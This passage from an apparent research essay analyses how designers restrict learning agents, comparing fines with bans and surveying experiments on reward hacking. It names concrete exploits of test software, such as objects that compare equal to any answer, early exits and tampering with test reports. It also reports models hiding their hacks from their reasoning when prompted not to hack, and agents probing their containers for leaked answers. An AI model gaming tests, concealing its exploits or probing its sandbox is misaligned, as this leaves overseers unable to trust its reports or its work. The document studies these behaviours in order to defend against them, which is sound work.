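Here σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of the cost of an extra unit. C″, which is positive, measures how steeply that cost rises with the amount, and B″, which is negative, measures how steeply the benefit of an extra unit falls. If σ² is zero, Δ is zero and the tools are equivalent. Otherwise the price is better when the cost line is steeper than the benefit line, and the order is better when it is less steep.

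For a learning agent, the product is restraint, its cost is the reward the agent gives up, and its benefit is the harm the agent avoids. The next table sets σ² to 1.

| Steepness of harm avoided (−B″) | Steepness of reward given up (C″) | Advantage of a fine (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |

The second row represents harm that worsens sharply past some point. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming. In the third row, each use of the exploit earns nearly the same as the one before, so a small error in the fine moves the agent from far too much restraint to far too little. The choice between a and b is the extreme case, because every use of a earns exactly 1 point, so C″ is zero.

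Weitzman starts from the principle that neither prices nor quantities deserve a general preference. But he observes that prices can be disastrous under many more conditions than quantities can, because Δ, the advantage of prices over quantities, has no lower limit as marginal costs flatten or marginal benefits steepen. He expects planners who don't know these slopes well to choose quantities in many circumstances, to avoid very bad mistakes.

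Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects both tools equally. It does matter if the harm and the agent's gain tend to rise together, and Weitzman shows that this shifts the comparison toward orders. Such a correlation seems plausible for loopholes, where an unusually high score may be a sign that something has gone badly wrong.

Weitzman's firm also bears the costs it responds to, whereas an agent trained on a proxy may respond to gains that exist only in the proxy, as with the faulty clock. If all the variation in the agent's apparent gain is false, the same algebra gives the fine an advantage of −σ²(C″ − B″) / (2C″²). This is negative for any slopes, so the fine is always worse. In the first row of the table, an advantage of 0.25 becomes a disadvantage of 0.75. Weitzman doesn't make this extension himself.

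A designer can use both tools. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity does better in expectation than a price or a quantity alone, since each is a special case of the combination. The warehouse designer could fine each trip through the corridor and cap the number of trips per week. The robot could still make the occasional urgent delivery, and a permanently broken clock couldn't send it through the corridor all day.

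### One description behind both tools

A fine and a ban both need something that identifies the behaviour to discourage. Osei uses the same cost signal for her fine and her proposed hard cap, and she wrote it for the two exploits she had already identified. Suppose a later version of the robot can also lay a rug over the sensor, so that every cell reads as clean. The sensor count rises by 4, the robot delivers nothing, and the cost is 0. The robot's score is then 4 − λ × 0 = 4, however large the fine. A cap of zero on the cost also permits the behaviour, and the cap's guarantee no longer holds.

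The quality of the description also explains why deletion beat fines in the earlier example with three cleaning policies, where deliveries set off the alarm too. If the designer could fine each rug directly, any fine above 0.25 would make delivery the best policy, with no upper limit. If the designer instead banned whatever set off the alarm, the ban would rule out delivery as well as covering, and the robot could only wait.

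A list of approved actions can block exploits that nobody has thought of, which is why Yudkowsky prefers it to a list of prohibited ones. But a designer can also penalize every action that isn't on the list, so the advantage comes from listing what is allowed, whether the designer prohibits or penalizes the rest.

The tools do differ when a designer can remove something but can't watch how the agent uses it. Taking the rugs out of the building stops the robot from covering dirt with them and requires no sensor, while a fine works only if something detects each time the robot uses one. Weitzman's example is pollution from open-pit mines. Measuring how much seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, so it is hard to charge a price per unit, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

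## Does a learner switch loopholes when one is closed?

Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy implies that a learner will replace a banned exploit with a similar one that is still allowed. Experiments that close a loophole and record what the learner does next have had mixed results. In one, a model exploited its tests nearly as often after the researchers closed two of three loopholes. In another, closing the known loopholes cut exploitation by almost 90%. The experiments differ in whether the model kept learning afterwards, how many loopholes remained, and how often the model could earn the reward without exploiting one.

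### Closing two loopholes out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on 3,200 programming-contest problems. They rewarded it for the share of an incomplete set of tests that its program passed. The testing software had three known loopholes, which let a program fool the comparison between its answer and the right one, end the test run early, or interfere with the tests' configuration. A complete set of tests served as the true reward. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

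At first, the model got better at writing correct programs. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training, then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. By about step 164, a quarter of its programs were hacks, and the share levelled off near 65%.

At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40%, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and went on training each copy under a different reward, without telling it that anything had changed. In three of the copies they closed two loopholes and left one open. These were the results 60 steps later:

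| Loophole left open | Hacks of that kind, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|
| Comparison of answers | 61% |
| Test configuration | 54% |
| Early ending | 49% |

Closing two of the three known loopholes mainly changed which one the model exploited. In each copy, 85–91% of hacks used the loophole left open. Every rate in the table is above the 40% at which the copies started, and at most 16 points below the level the model reached with all three loopholes open.

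The model's answers to questions changed before its programs did. At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model a program and asked whether it solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. In the three copies, the grades for explaining the remaining kind of exploit rose 12, 15 and 17 steps before the model began to use that kind more. A developer tracking these answers would have had a short warning of which kind of exploit was about to become more common. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from three copies of one model that was already hacking when the copies diverged.

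Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the complete tests, which removed the reward for every hack. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and honest solutions recovered. But the model's ability to explain the hacks hardly changed. For about 73% of a fixed set, it could still explain that the program was wrong, that the tests would accept it, and why. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the start of training.

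Only a random reward made the model lose its ability to explain hacks. The share it could explain fell from 74% to about 15% in 70 steps. This isn't a useful remedy, because the model can't learn to program from a random reward.

In another copy, the researchers closed all three loopholes. This test comes closest to Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns exploits that the designer hasn't thought of. The researchers report that the model's answers to the questions stayed about as good as before, but they don't say whether it found a fourth kind of exploit. So the experiment shows a learner moving to a loophole that the researchers knew about and deliberately left open. The model may also have practised that exploit before step 180, in which case it had little to discover. Beigi and colleagues note that a controlled set of known exploits may not capture the diversity of real ones.

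### A rulebook that grows with each exploit

To test whether a learner finds new loopholes, researchers need a setting with more loopholes than anyone could list. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings in which a language model earns points under a set of written rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. In one, the model plans trips for an airline passenger, earning points when the passenger arrives cheaply and losing them if the airline imposes a sanction.

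In each round, the model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes six strategies in ordinary prose. Another language model works out what would happen and calculates the score. A strategy that breaks a rule earns nothing. A permitted strategy earns more the better it scores against the others in its group, with a bonus if it beats the best score so far. After each round, a language model writes a new rule against each successful exploit, and the next round's strategies must obey the new rules. The procedure resembles Yudkowsky's story of programmers who add one prohibition at a time.

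With ten rounds of training per setting, the model's strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, although nobody had asked it to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues then extended training to 100 rounds in five of the settings:

| Setting | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score (from 0) | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
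| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |

The model found 219 loopholes in all, and the researchers report that it was still finding new ones at the end, despite 198 added rules.

The scores are more encouraging for the rule-writer. The best score came within the first 13 rounds in three of the five settings and by round 50 in the other two. In four settings, the pass rate in the last round was 0%, which suggests that the accumulated rules excluded everything the model wrote in that round. The rules probably closed the highest-scoring exploits early and left lower-scoring ones. Counting all loopholes equally therefore overstates how much the rules failed.

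Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about the late strategies. They say many kept the original exploit and described it in language that fitted the new rules, which they found in the drug-patent and credit-card settings. They blame the rules, many of which banned the visible way a strategy had scored points but not the mechanism that made it work.

Real drug regulation shows how this can happen. A company that sells a brand-name drug profits from every month without a cheaper copy on the market. In 2003 the United States Congress stopped companies from obtaining more than one automatic 30-month delay against each application to sell a copy. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that settlements in which the company pays a rival to wait are subject to antitrust law. Bills against other methods of delay, such as moving patients to a slightly different product, had still not passed in 2026. Each measure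 targets one way of delaying a rival but leaves the profit from delay unchanged. The model's exploits led to the first two restrictions in the same order, and then to versions of the bills that had not passed. The researchers caution that the method tends to reproduce this order but does not guarantee it.

They also measured the depth of loopholes in two ways. For the static measure, a language model describes the gap in the rules that a strategy exploits and lists the fewest separate rules that would close it. For the dynamic measure, they pool the strategies found by several methods. In each of five rounds, they add a rule against the most common surviving loophole, and a language model judges which strategies still work. They compared the trained model's loopholes with those from an evolutionary search, which mixes and alters strategies without training the model. Both sets needed about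 the same number of rules to close, but the trained model's loopholes survived markedly longer. Rules written against other exploits less often closed the gaps that its exploits depended on.

Both measures rely on a language model's judgement. People checked a related judgement, whether a strategy exploits the loophole that a given amendment closes, and agreed with the language model in 93 of 100 cases. That check doesn't cover whether a strategy survives a new rule. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses a stricter standard for software, counting a repair only if a correct program passes the new test and the exploit fails it. This standard can't be applied to a simulated regulation because there is no such test to run.

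Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, which delayed the first successful exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. A fine affects only strategies that incur it, and the model's airline plan included precautions against the sanctions that carried fines. Of the training changes the researchers tried, making the model's choice of words less random had the largest effect, reducing the share of amendments matched from 70% to 57% in three settings. This restricted which strategies the model tried without changing the scoring.

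The simulation favours the exploiter in several ways. The rule-writer is a language model that responds to one strategy at a time, whereas a legislature can rewrite a whole law. Only a new best score earns the bonus, so an ordinary, law-abiding plan earns less once someone has found a higher-scoring one. A simulated score also can't measure how much damage an exploit would do outside the simulation, as the researchers acknowledge.

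### Models that have finished training

The main evidence on the other side is Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where hardening the environment removed most exploits and hardly changed the success rate (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Thaman tested 13 finished models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, with 15 minutes for each task, and no model learned anything from one task that it could use in the next.

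The software recorded every command and used fixed rules to sort exploits into six kinds, including copying answers from leftover files, altering the scoring software and faking intermediate results. Thaman modelled the unhardened version on common practice, in which the agent can read the scoring files, and didn't plant any exploits.

He then tried each of the four hardening measures alone:

| Measure | Exploit rate |
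|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes that must carry through each step | 5.2% |
| Checks on every step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Scoring software out of the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Thaman doesn't test for switching, but these figures allow a rough check. Each measure alone cut the rate by between 20% and 42%. If the models had switched exploits as readily as the model in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, each measure alone would have cut it very little, because the other exploits stayed available, and only the combination would have worked. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 points there were to remove, so some measures must have blocked the same exploits. Most models that lost an exploit apparently didn't replace it with another that the software could detect.

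In one case, OpenAI's o3 model found a leftover index during a log-searching task and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed access to the index, o3 solved the task honestly instead of switching to another loophole.

Thaman doesn't report the mix of exploit kinds separately for the hardened tasks, so we can't tell from his data whether the remaining 0.8% consisted of different kinds. Across all models and tasks, faked intermediate results made up 31% of exploits and leaked information 24%. His rules could also miss a kind that nobody had described. He read 50 runs that the software had passed as clean and found no missed exploits, but he still treats the reported rates as lower bounds. He expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the stronger models that have followed.

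### Coarser controls in a traffic simulation

An older experiment restricted the agent without aiming at any particular loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control the acceleration of a few cars in simulated traffic. They rounded each chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so with a step of 0.5, a choice of 1.3 became 1.5. Agents with coarse steps earned about the same proxy reward as agents with fine ones, and a higher true reward.

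Finer control apparently gave the agents ways to earn the same proxy score while doing worse on the true goal. Another test in the same simulation, which varied the size of the agent's network instead of the rounding, illustrates this kind of behaviour. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true goal was a short average journey. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the slip road, which let the many cars on the highway drive faster but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

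Pan and colleagues trained each agent with a fixed step size from the start, so they didn't test what happens when a designer closes a loophole that an agent is already using. Their result comes from one traffic task and one size of network, but it suggests that a blunt restriction can help a designer who doesn't know where the loopholes are, at least while the learner is too limited to find a way round it. More capable learners may find one. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate at the end of training was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

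### Why all of these results can hold

Closing the same exploit can succeed in one case and fail in another, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a model uses exploit A on 30% of its attempts, uses exploit B on 1%, and works honestly on the remaining 69%. The exploits always earn the reward, while honest attempts earn it only when they succeed. The designer then closes A. If training continues, each round multiplies each approach's share of attempts by how often it earned the reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

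| Situation after A is closed | B's share at once | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training, honest attempts succeed 90% of the time | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Training, honest attempts succeed 50% of the time | 1% | 32% | 94% |

The top row resembles the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. A finished model's habits are fixed, so if most of its exploits were of a kind the designer has now closed, the rate drops and stays down. The bottom row resembles the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, where training continued and the model passed the complete tests at most about half the time. An exploit that was rare when the designer closed the other loophole can become the usual behaviour, because the reward keeps reinforcing it.

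In one early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), the model used exposed reference solutions in 12% of its attempts on a set of coding tasks, but those attempts made up 43% of the ones that earned a reward. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so it reinforced the exploit far more than its 12% share of attempts would suggest. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. The one that went through reinforcement learning straight from the base model used exploits in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for the other. All of their training after pretraining differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gap.

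A fixed model can also find many loopholes if someone asks it often enough. Liu and colleagues gave an untrained copy of their model the same growing list of rules and the same number of attempts, and it matched 43% of the real amendments, while the trained model matched 61%. When they drew all 60 strategies at once from the untrained model, with no list of new rules, it matched 54%. In the settings with planted loopholes, training gave no advantage over the best untrained method. Continued training makes switching more likely and more persistent, but in that study it helped only modestly in finding loopholes.

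The number of loopholes matters because exploit B can grow only if it exists. Closing every loophole is feasible in Osei's gridworld but much harder in real training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during a single run, though some of these repaired broken tasks rather than loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to attack the environments before training. The agent found many exploits that the developers hadn't seen during training and that their existing clean-up didn't cover, and they repeated the process until it could find no more. This gives a designer a practical stopping point, but a stronger learner may find exploits that the attacker missed.

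A remaining exploit spreads faster when honest work succeeds less often. Thaman tested this on the finished models by writing harder versions of his tasks with the same exploits available. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions, and the average rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks and used them in 1.8% of the harder ones, though a difference that small in a single model could be chance.

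The same holds during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on easier coding problems hacked less often. In the invented calculation, if honest work succeeds 90% of the time, exploit B takes over more slowly but still does so eventually. But in the experiment, the researchers doubled the training from 400 steps to 800 to see whether the hacking had only been delayed, and the rate hardly changed.

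## Is the permitted set the one the designer had in mind?

A designer can close a loophole only by knowing what the agent can do. Osei's bound on the masked cleaning robot holds only if her list includes every way the robot can hide dirt. The shield on the hot-water tank works only if water never flows in faster than 2 litres a second. In both cases the designer relies on a description that may not match the system she built.

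The intended set contains the policies the designer believes are permitted. The actual set contains every policy that the agent's actions, controller and environment allow. A proof about the intended set applies to the agent only if the actual set contains no other policies. If it contains others, the largest gap between proxy return and true return may be bigger than the designer calculated.

The permitted set can include policies the designer didn't intend if the simulator has faults, if the agent can still use information the designer meant to remove, or if the designer states a rule but doesn't enforce it. The set can also be too small if closing a loophole removes legitimate ways of doing the task.

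*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. It distinguishes agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, "leading to behaviors that developers thought were impossible". One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success, and another system got round human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Most of the accounts come from projects that were not designed to provoke such behaviour. But the researchers chose the accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such cases are.

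Dharna and colleagues say their categories overlap somewhat, and one of their examples shows why. A house-cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might put things in the wrong cabinets. The designer could blame the reward, because it doesn't cover the insides of cabinets, or the environment, because the robot can open them. Changing either would work, so calling this a reward fault or an environment fault is partly a choice about where to fix it.

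### Walls with gaps in time

Simulators add policies to the actual set when they simplify the physics. Suppose a simulated robot has to walk round a wall 10 cm thick. The simulator moves the robot ten times a second and checks after each move whether its centre is inside the wall. A slow robot that walks into the wall will be inside it for at least one check, and the simulator will stop it. A fast one can pass through, because it can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next.

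| Speed | Distance between checks | Chance of getting through from a random starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 8 cm | 0% |
| 1.2 m/s | 12 cm | 17% |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 cm | 33% |
| 2.0 m/s | 20 cm | 50% |

The simulator checks for collisions only at the robot's successive positions, so a learner that discovers this can adjust its approach and pass through the wall every time. The list of actions doesn't show this gap, and a penalty for touching the wall wouldn't help, because the simulator never registers contact. Capping the speed at 0.9 m/s or checking the whole path between positions would close the gap. Otherwise, the learned policy will walk a physical robot into a wall.

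Physical equipment has the opposite problem, because it contains things the designer didn't consider. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an early case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring designs and varies them, to find a circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal. The search worked on physical transistors connected by switches on a board. One successful circuit used the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified them instead of generating its own signal.

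The designer intended to permit only circuits made from the parts on the board, but the actual set also included circuits that used radio signals from anything else in the laboratory. The output did oscillate, so measuring it more accurately would have changed nothing. A metal enclosure that kept radio waves out would have closed the loophole, and so would a simulation that left out the signals from the computers next door.

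### Answers left within reach

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real software projects. The designer finds a bug that developers have already fixed, restores the project to its state just before the fix, and asks the agent for a repair. Tests then check whether the repair works. The designer intends the agent to work out the repair from the code and the bug report, but the permitted set also includes finding a copy of the developers' fix.

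An agent can find it in the project's version history, the stored record of every change. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, explains that tasks in one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, contain the original project, and that agents can reach its later history unless someone removes it. The US standards agency NIST reports that users of another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, caught agents looking ahead in a project's history this way. NIST also reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models searching the web for benchmark answers. The models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

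A leak does more harm in training than in an evaluation, because training reinforces a copied repair just as it would one the agent worked out itself. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's engineers looked for such leaks. Their agents found published fixes in newer releases of the package they were repairing, in the project's current source code and in public discussions of the bug. The training environments also contained traces of the correct repair, because the engineers had sometimes built a project with it already applied. These traces were in logs, compiled files and caches, some of them outside the project's folder.

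They deleted those traces and every change recorded after the starting point, cut the environments off from the network, and told the agents not to look up existing solutions. They kept the third-party libraries that an agent needs to rebuild the project offline, because deleting them would also have blocked honest work.

After several rounds of clean-up, the engineers' attacking agent could find no more exploits. They still audited the model's behaviour throughout training, because they reasoned that a changing policy may discover shortcuts the attacking agent had missed.

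When a grading model confirmed that an attempt on a coding task had relied on a leaked answer, the engineers set its reward to zero. This matters because the training method compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose 16 attempts at one task include 4 honest successes, 4 successes from a leak and 8 failures, with 1 point for a success:

| Kind of attempt | Reward minus average, leak undetected | Reward minus average, leak detected |
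|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Success from a leak | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Failure | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Training reinforces an undetected leak as much as honest work. Once the grader detects the leak, training discourages it as much as failure and reinforces honest successes more strongly. The leak remains in the set of actions the agent can actually take, so Xiaomi was using a change in reward to make up for gaps in its restrictions.

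Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step, not counting any hacks the grader missed. The title of an outside audit by Vals AI, *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*, also seems hard to reconcile with an attacking agent's failure to find an exploit in any environment, unless the audit examined different tasks.

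### Searching a sealed environment

An agent may look for a copy of the answer even after the developer has removed them all. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran eight models three times each on every one of 20 difficult repair tasks from three large projects, the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. The agents could read the project but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed later changes from the version history, so the agents had no answer to find.

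Gui sorted the agents' attempts to find one into three levels of severity. Looking for later versions of the project through ordinary version-control tools was low, searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes was high, and leaving the project to search the rest of the machine or probing the limits of the agent's container was critical. Gui counted it as honest to browse the project's history in the ordinary way or to remember a fix seen in the model's original training.

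Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the harder tasks. No model did so when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice or to add one missing label to an image format. One of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks was a build failure, for which searching the machine is ordinary work. On the other nine, two MiniMax models made attempts on eight and Kimi K2.7 Code on none. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, made none on any of the 20 tasks apart from that build failure.

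In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a fault that appeared when the Linux kernel unloaded a networking component. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be somewhere in the files. It searched the project's history, the network and the rest of the machine, found nothing, and went back to planning a repair. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix for its video-decoding bug existed, failed to download it, and then worked out a repair by analysis. Both runs resemble a run by o3 in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where o3 solved a task honestly after losing access to the leaked answers.

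These results support removing the information, because the restrictions held even against agents that searched hard. They are weaker evidence about why the agents searched. Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that the models learned in leaky training environments, but the experiment didn't examine their training. An engineer with a real bug would also check whether someone had already fixed it, and would usually be right to. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, one of the models whose training environments Xiaomi had cleaned, still searched on three of the nine tasks. It may have learned to do so before the clean-up or in some other part of its training.

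### Rules that nothing enforces

A designer can also write a rule into the prompt, but this doesn't change which programs the model can run. A forbidden program still runs and still earns its reward. The rule can only change how likely the model is to try one, much as a different starting policy would.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems, using test software with known weaknesses. The prompt described three ways to exploit the software: ending the test run early, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, and interfering with how it reports results. The prompt had one of five endings, which ranged from a request to hack to help the researchers find weaknesses, to a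 statement that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would hack.

The researchers also checked each program with a stricter evaluator that blocked these three exploits, but didn't train on its results. Under every ending, all four models passed the weak tests more and more often, while their pass rate on the strict tests stayed near zero. The two endings that prohibited hacking delayed and modestly reduced it but didn't prevent it.

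The rewards help explain why. Each answer could earn 1 point for a correctly formatted explanation of the model's reasoning and 4 more for passing the weak tests. Honest attempts almost never passed because the problems were too hard for these models, so a model that obeyed the rule could expect about 1 point. A successful hack earned up to 5, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule.

The prohibition had a larger effect on what the models wrote about their programs. The researchers asked another language model to read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack and judge whether it revealed the hack. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

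| Ending of the prompt | Reasoning reveals the hack | Reasoning leaves it out | Reasoning presents it as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to hack | 98.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Tells the model not to hack | 0.0% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| Calls hacking a sign of misalignment | 1.7% | 37.1% | 61.2% |

For this model, an unenforced rule left the designer worse informed, because the hacks continued but no longer showed in its reasoning. When the researchers questioned a copy trained under the strongest prohibition, it still identified the three methods as hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking. Among the other models, Gemma-3-12B still revealed about 89% of its hacks under both prohibitions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B hid most of its hacks even under the neutral ending.

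Every version of the prompt described the exploits, so the models may have learned them from the same prompt that prohibited them. In a separate set of runs, the prompt didn't mention hacking, but the models had read synthetic documents about the test software before training. All four still learned to hack, so the description in the prompt wasn't necessary, although some knowledge of the software may have been.

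Prompts can have more effect after a model has finished training, when no reward reinforces breaking the rule. Gui cites audits in which several open models attempted shortcuts in most of their runs. Cutting off the network didn't stop the attempts, but naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced them.

A designer can enforce a stated rule by adding a reviewer. Hu and colleagues had a separate model accept or reject each program before release. The reviewers blocked most hacks, but even reviewers that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests.

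### Repairs tested against weaker agents

Xiaomi's engineers had a reason to stop when their attacking agent found nothing more, but its failures don't rule out a successful attack. Suppose an agent makes 300 independent attempts to break an environment and fails every time. If its chance of success were 1% per attempt, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the designer can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1%. But if the chance is just below 1%, a training step with 25,000 attempts could still produce about 250 successes. The calculation also doesn't cover an agent that tries different attacks.

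The strict evaluator of Hu and colleagues ran the program directly, which blocked all three known exploits but left another open. In the runs without hacking in the prompt, the two Qwen models still sometimes passed it, and the researchers found that this was mainly because their programs contained memorised answers to the test cases. The evaluator used the same test cases as the weak tests, so a program that only returned the expected answers passed both. Anyone who treated a pass on the strict tests as the true reward would have counted those programs as solutions.

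Another of their experiments compared stronger and weaker models directly. They took a small model that had learned to hack and showed its programs to other models as examples from a teammate. The examples came from other tasks, and the other models had received no training to hack. These are the shares of their own programs that turned out to be hacks after ten examples from a Qwen2.5-Coder-14B model that mostly interfered with test reports:

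| Model that saw the examples | Programs that were hacks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |

A designer who tested this arrangement with Llama-3.3-70B would have found no problem, but Claude Opus 4.7 would then have hacked in most of its programs. More capable models aren't always more likely to copy the exploit, and GPT-5.5 did so at a low rate. But that rate depended partly on how the researchers tested it. When they let GPT-5.5 revise programs that had failed, it hacked at some point on about a quarter of those tasks.

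Other agents' work is another kind of information within reach, and Hu and colleagues calculate when a hack in it will spread. Suppose each coder sees k earlier programs that passed the weak tests, and a small share x of those programs are hacks. The coder's chance of seeing one is about kx. If a coder who sees one hack copies it with probability θ, hacks make up about kxθ of the next programs. If coders who see no hacks pass with probability u, the next share of hacks among passing programs is about x multiplied by

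R = kθ/u.

Hacks spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.6 when coders pass honestly 80% of the time, and 1.7 when they pass honestly 30% of the time. The same hack therefore spreads further on harder tasks, because fewer honest programs dilute it. The estimated R was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the programs it was given included comments justifying the hack. In those chains, hacks became more common even after the model that introduced them was no longer in the chain.

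Deleting the answer avoids some of these difficulties, but a capable model may have already learned it in training. Gui notes that a leading model may have memorized the whole source code of a well-known project, and no restriction on the environment can undo that. Some of the tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* came from everyday requests by Xiaomi's own employees, for which agents wrote new tests. Such requests are less likely to have a published fix that a model could find or have memorized.

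## What restriction gains and loses in learning, and what happens when it is lifted

Even a restriction that permits exactly what the designer intended may exclude a policy better than any it allows. The agent may also learn nothing about the excluded behaviour, which matters if the restriction is later lifted.

### Two parts of the loss

Let π* be the best policy of all, π_P the best policy in the permitted set P, and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. The agent's loss against the best policy splits into two parts:

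J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_P)] + [J(π_P) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the value that the restriction excludes, which is zero if P contains the best policy. The second is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy in P, and only this shortfall shrinks with more training. Tightening the restriction never reduces the first bracket, but it often reduces the second because the learner has fewer policies to search.

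Suppose a delivery robot can take any of 100 routes, worth 1 to 100 points. It tries some of them at random, never the same one twice, and keeps the best. A designer who knows the area roughly permits only ten routes, which happen to be the ones worth 81 to 90. These are the average losses against the 100-point route:

| Routes tried | Loss with all 100 routes | Loss with ten routes (excluded value + shortfall) |
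|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The restricted robot does better with fewer than eight trials and worse with more. Its advantage comes entirely from the designer's knowledge. If the designer had picked ten routes at random, the robot would on average do no better than the unrestricted one over the first ten trials, and then it would stop improving.

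The formula uses a single reward throughout. If the excluded policies include one that exploits a loophole in the proxy reward, the first bracket may be a loss under the proxy but a gain under the true reward.

### Removing, merging and simplifying game controls

In 2020, Kanervisto and colleagues measured the gains and losses from restricting an agent's actions in video games. They trained agents on a toy navigation task, six Atari games, three scenarios in the shooter Doom, the platform game Obstacle Tower and four small tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. Their results are mostly learning curves, which show the size of many effects only roughly.

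Removing actions helped most in StarCraft II, which has hundreds of basic commands and up to billions of ways to fill in their details. In a task about building soldiers, masking unavailable commands was crucial for learning, and deleting every command the task didn't need then raised the final score significantly. In a task about gathering resources, deletion made training much quicker. Even agents acting at random scored better on these two tasks with fewer commands. Deletion did not help in two simpler tasks, collecting minerals and fighting a small battle. In Obstacle Tower, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly than those that couldn't.

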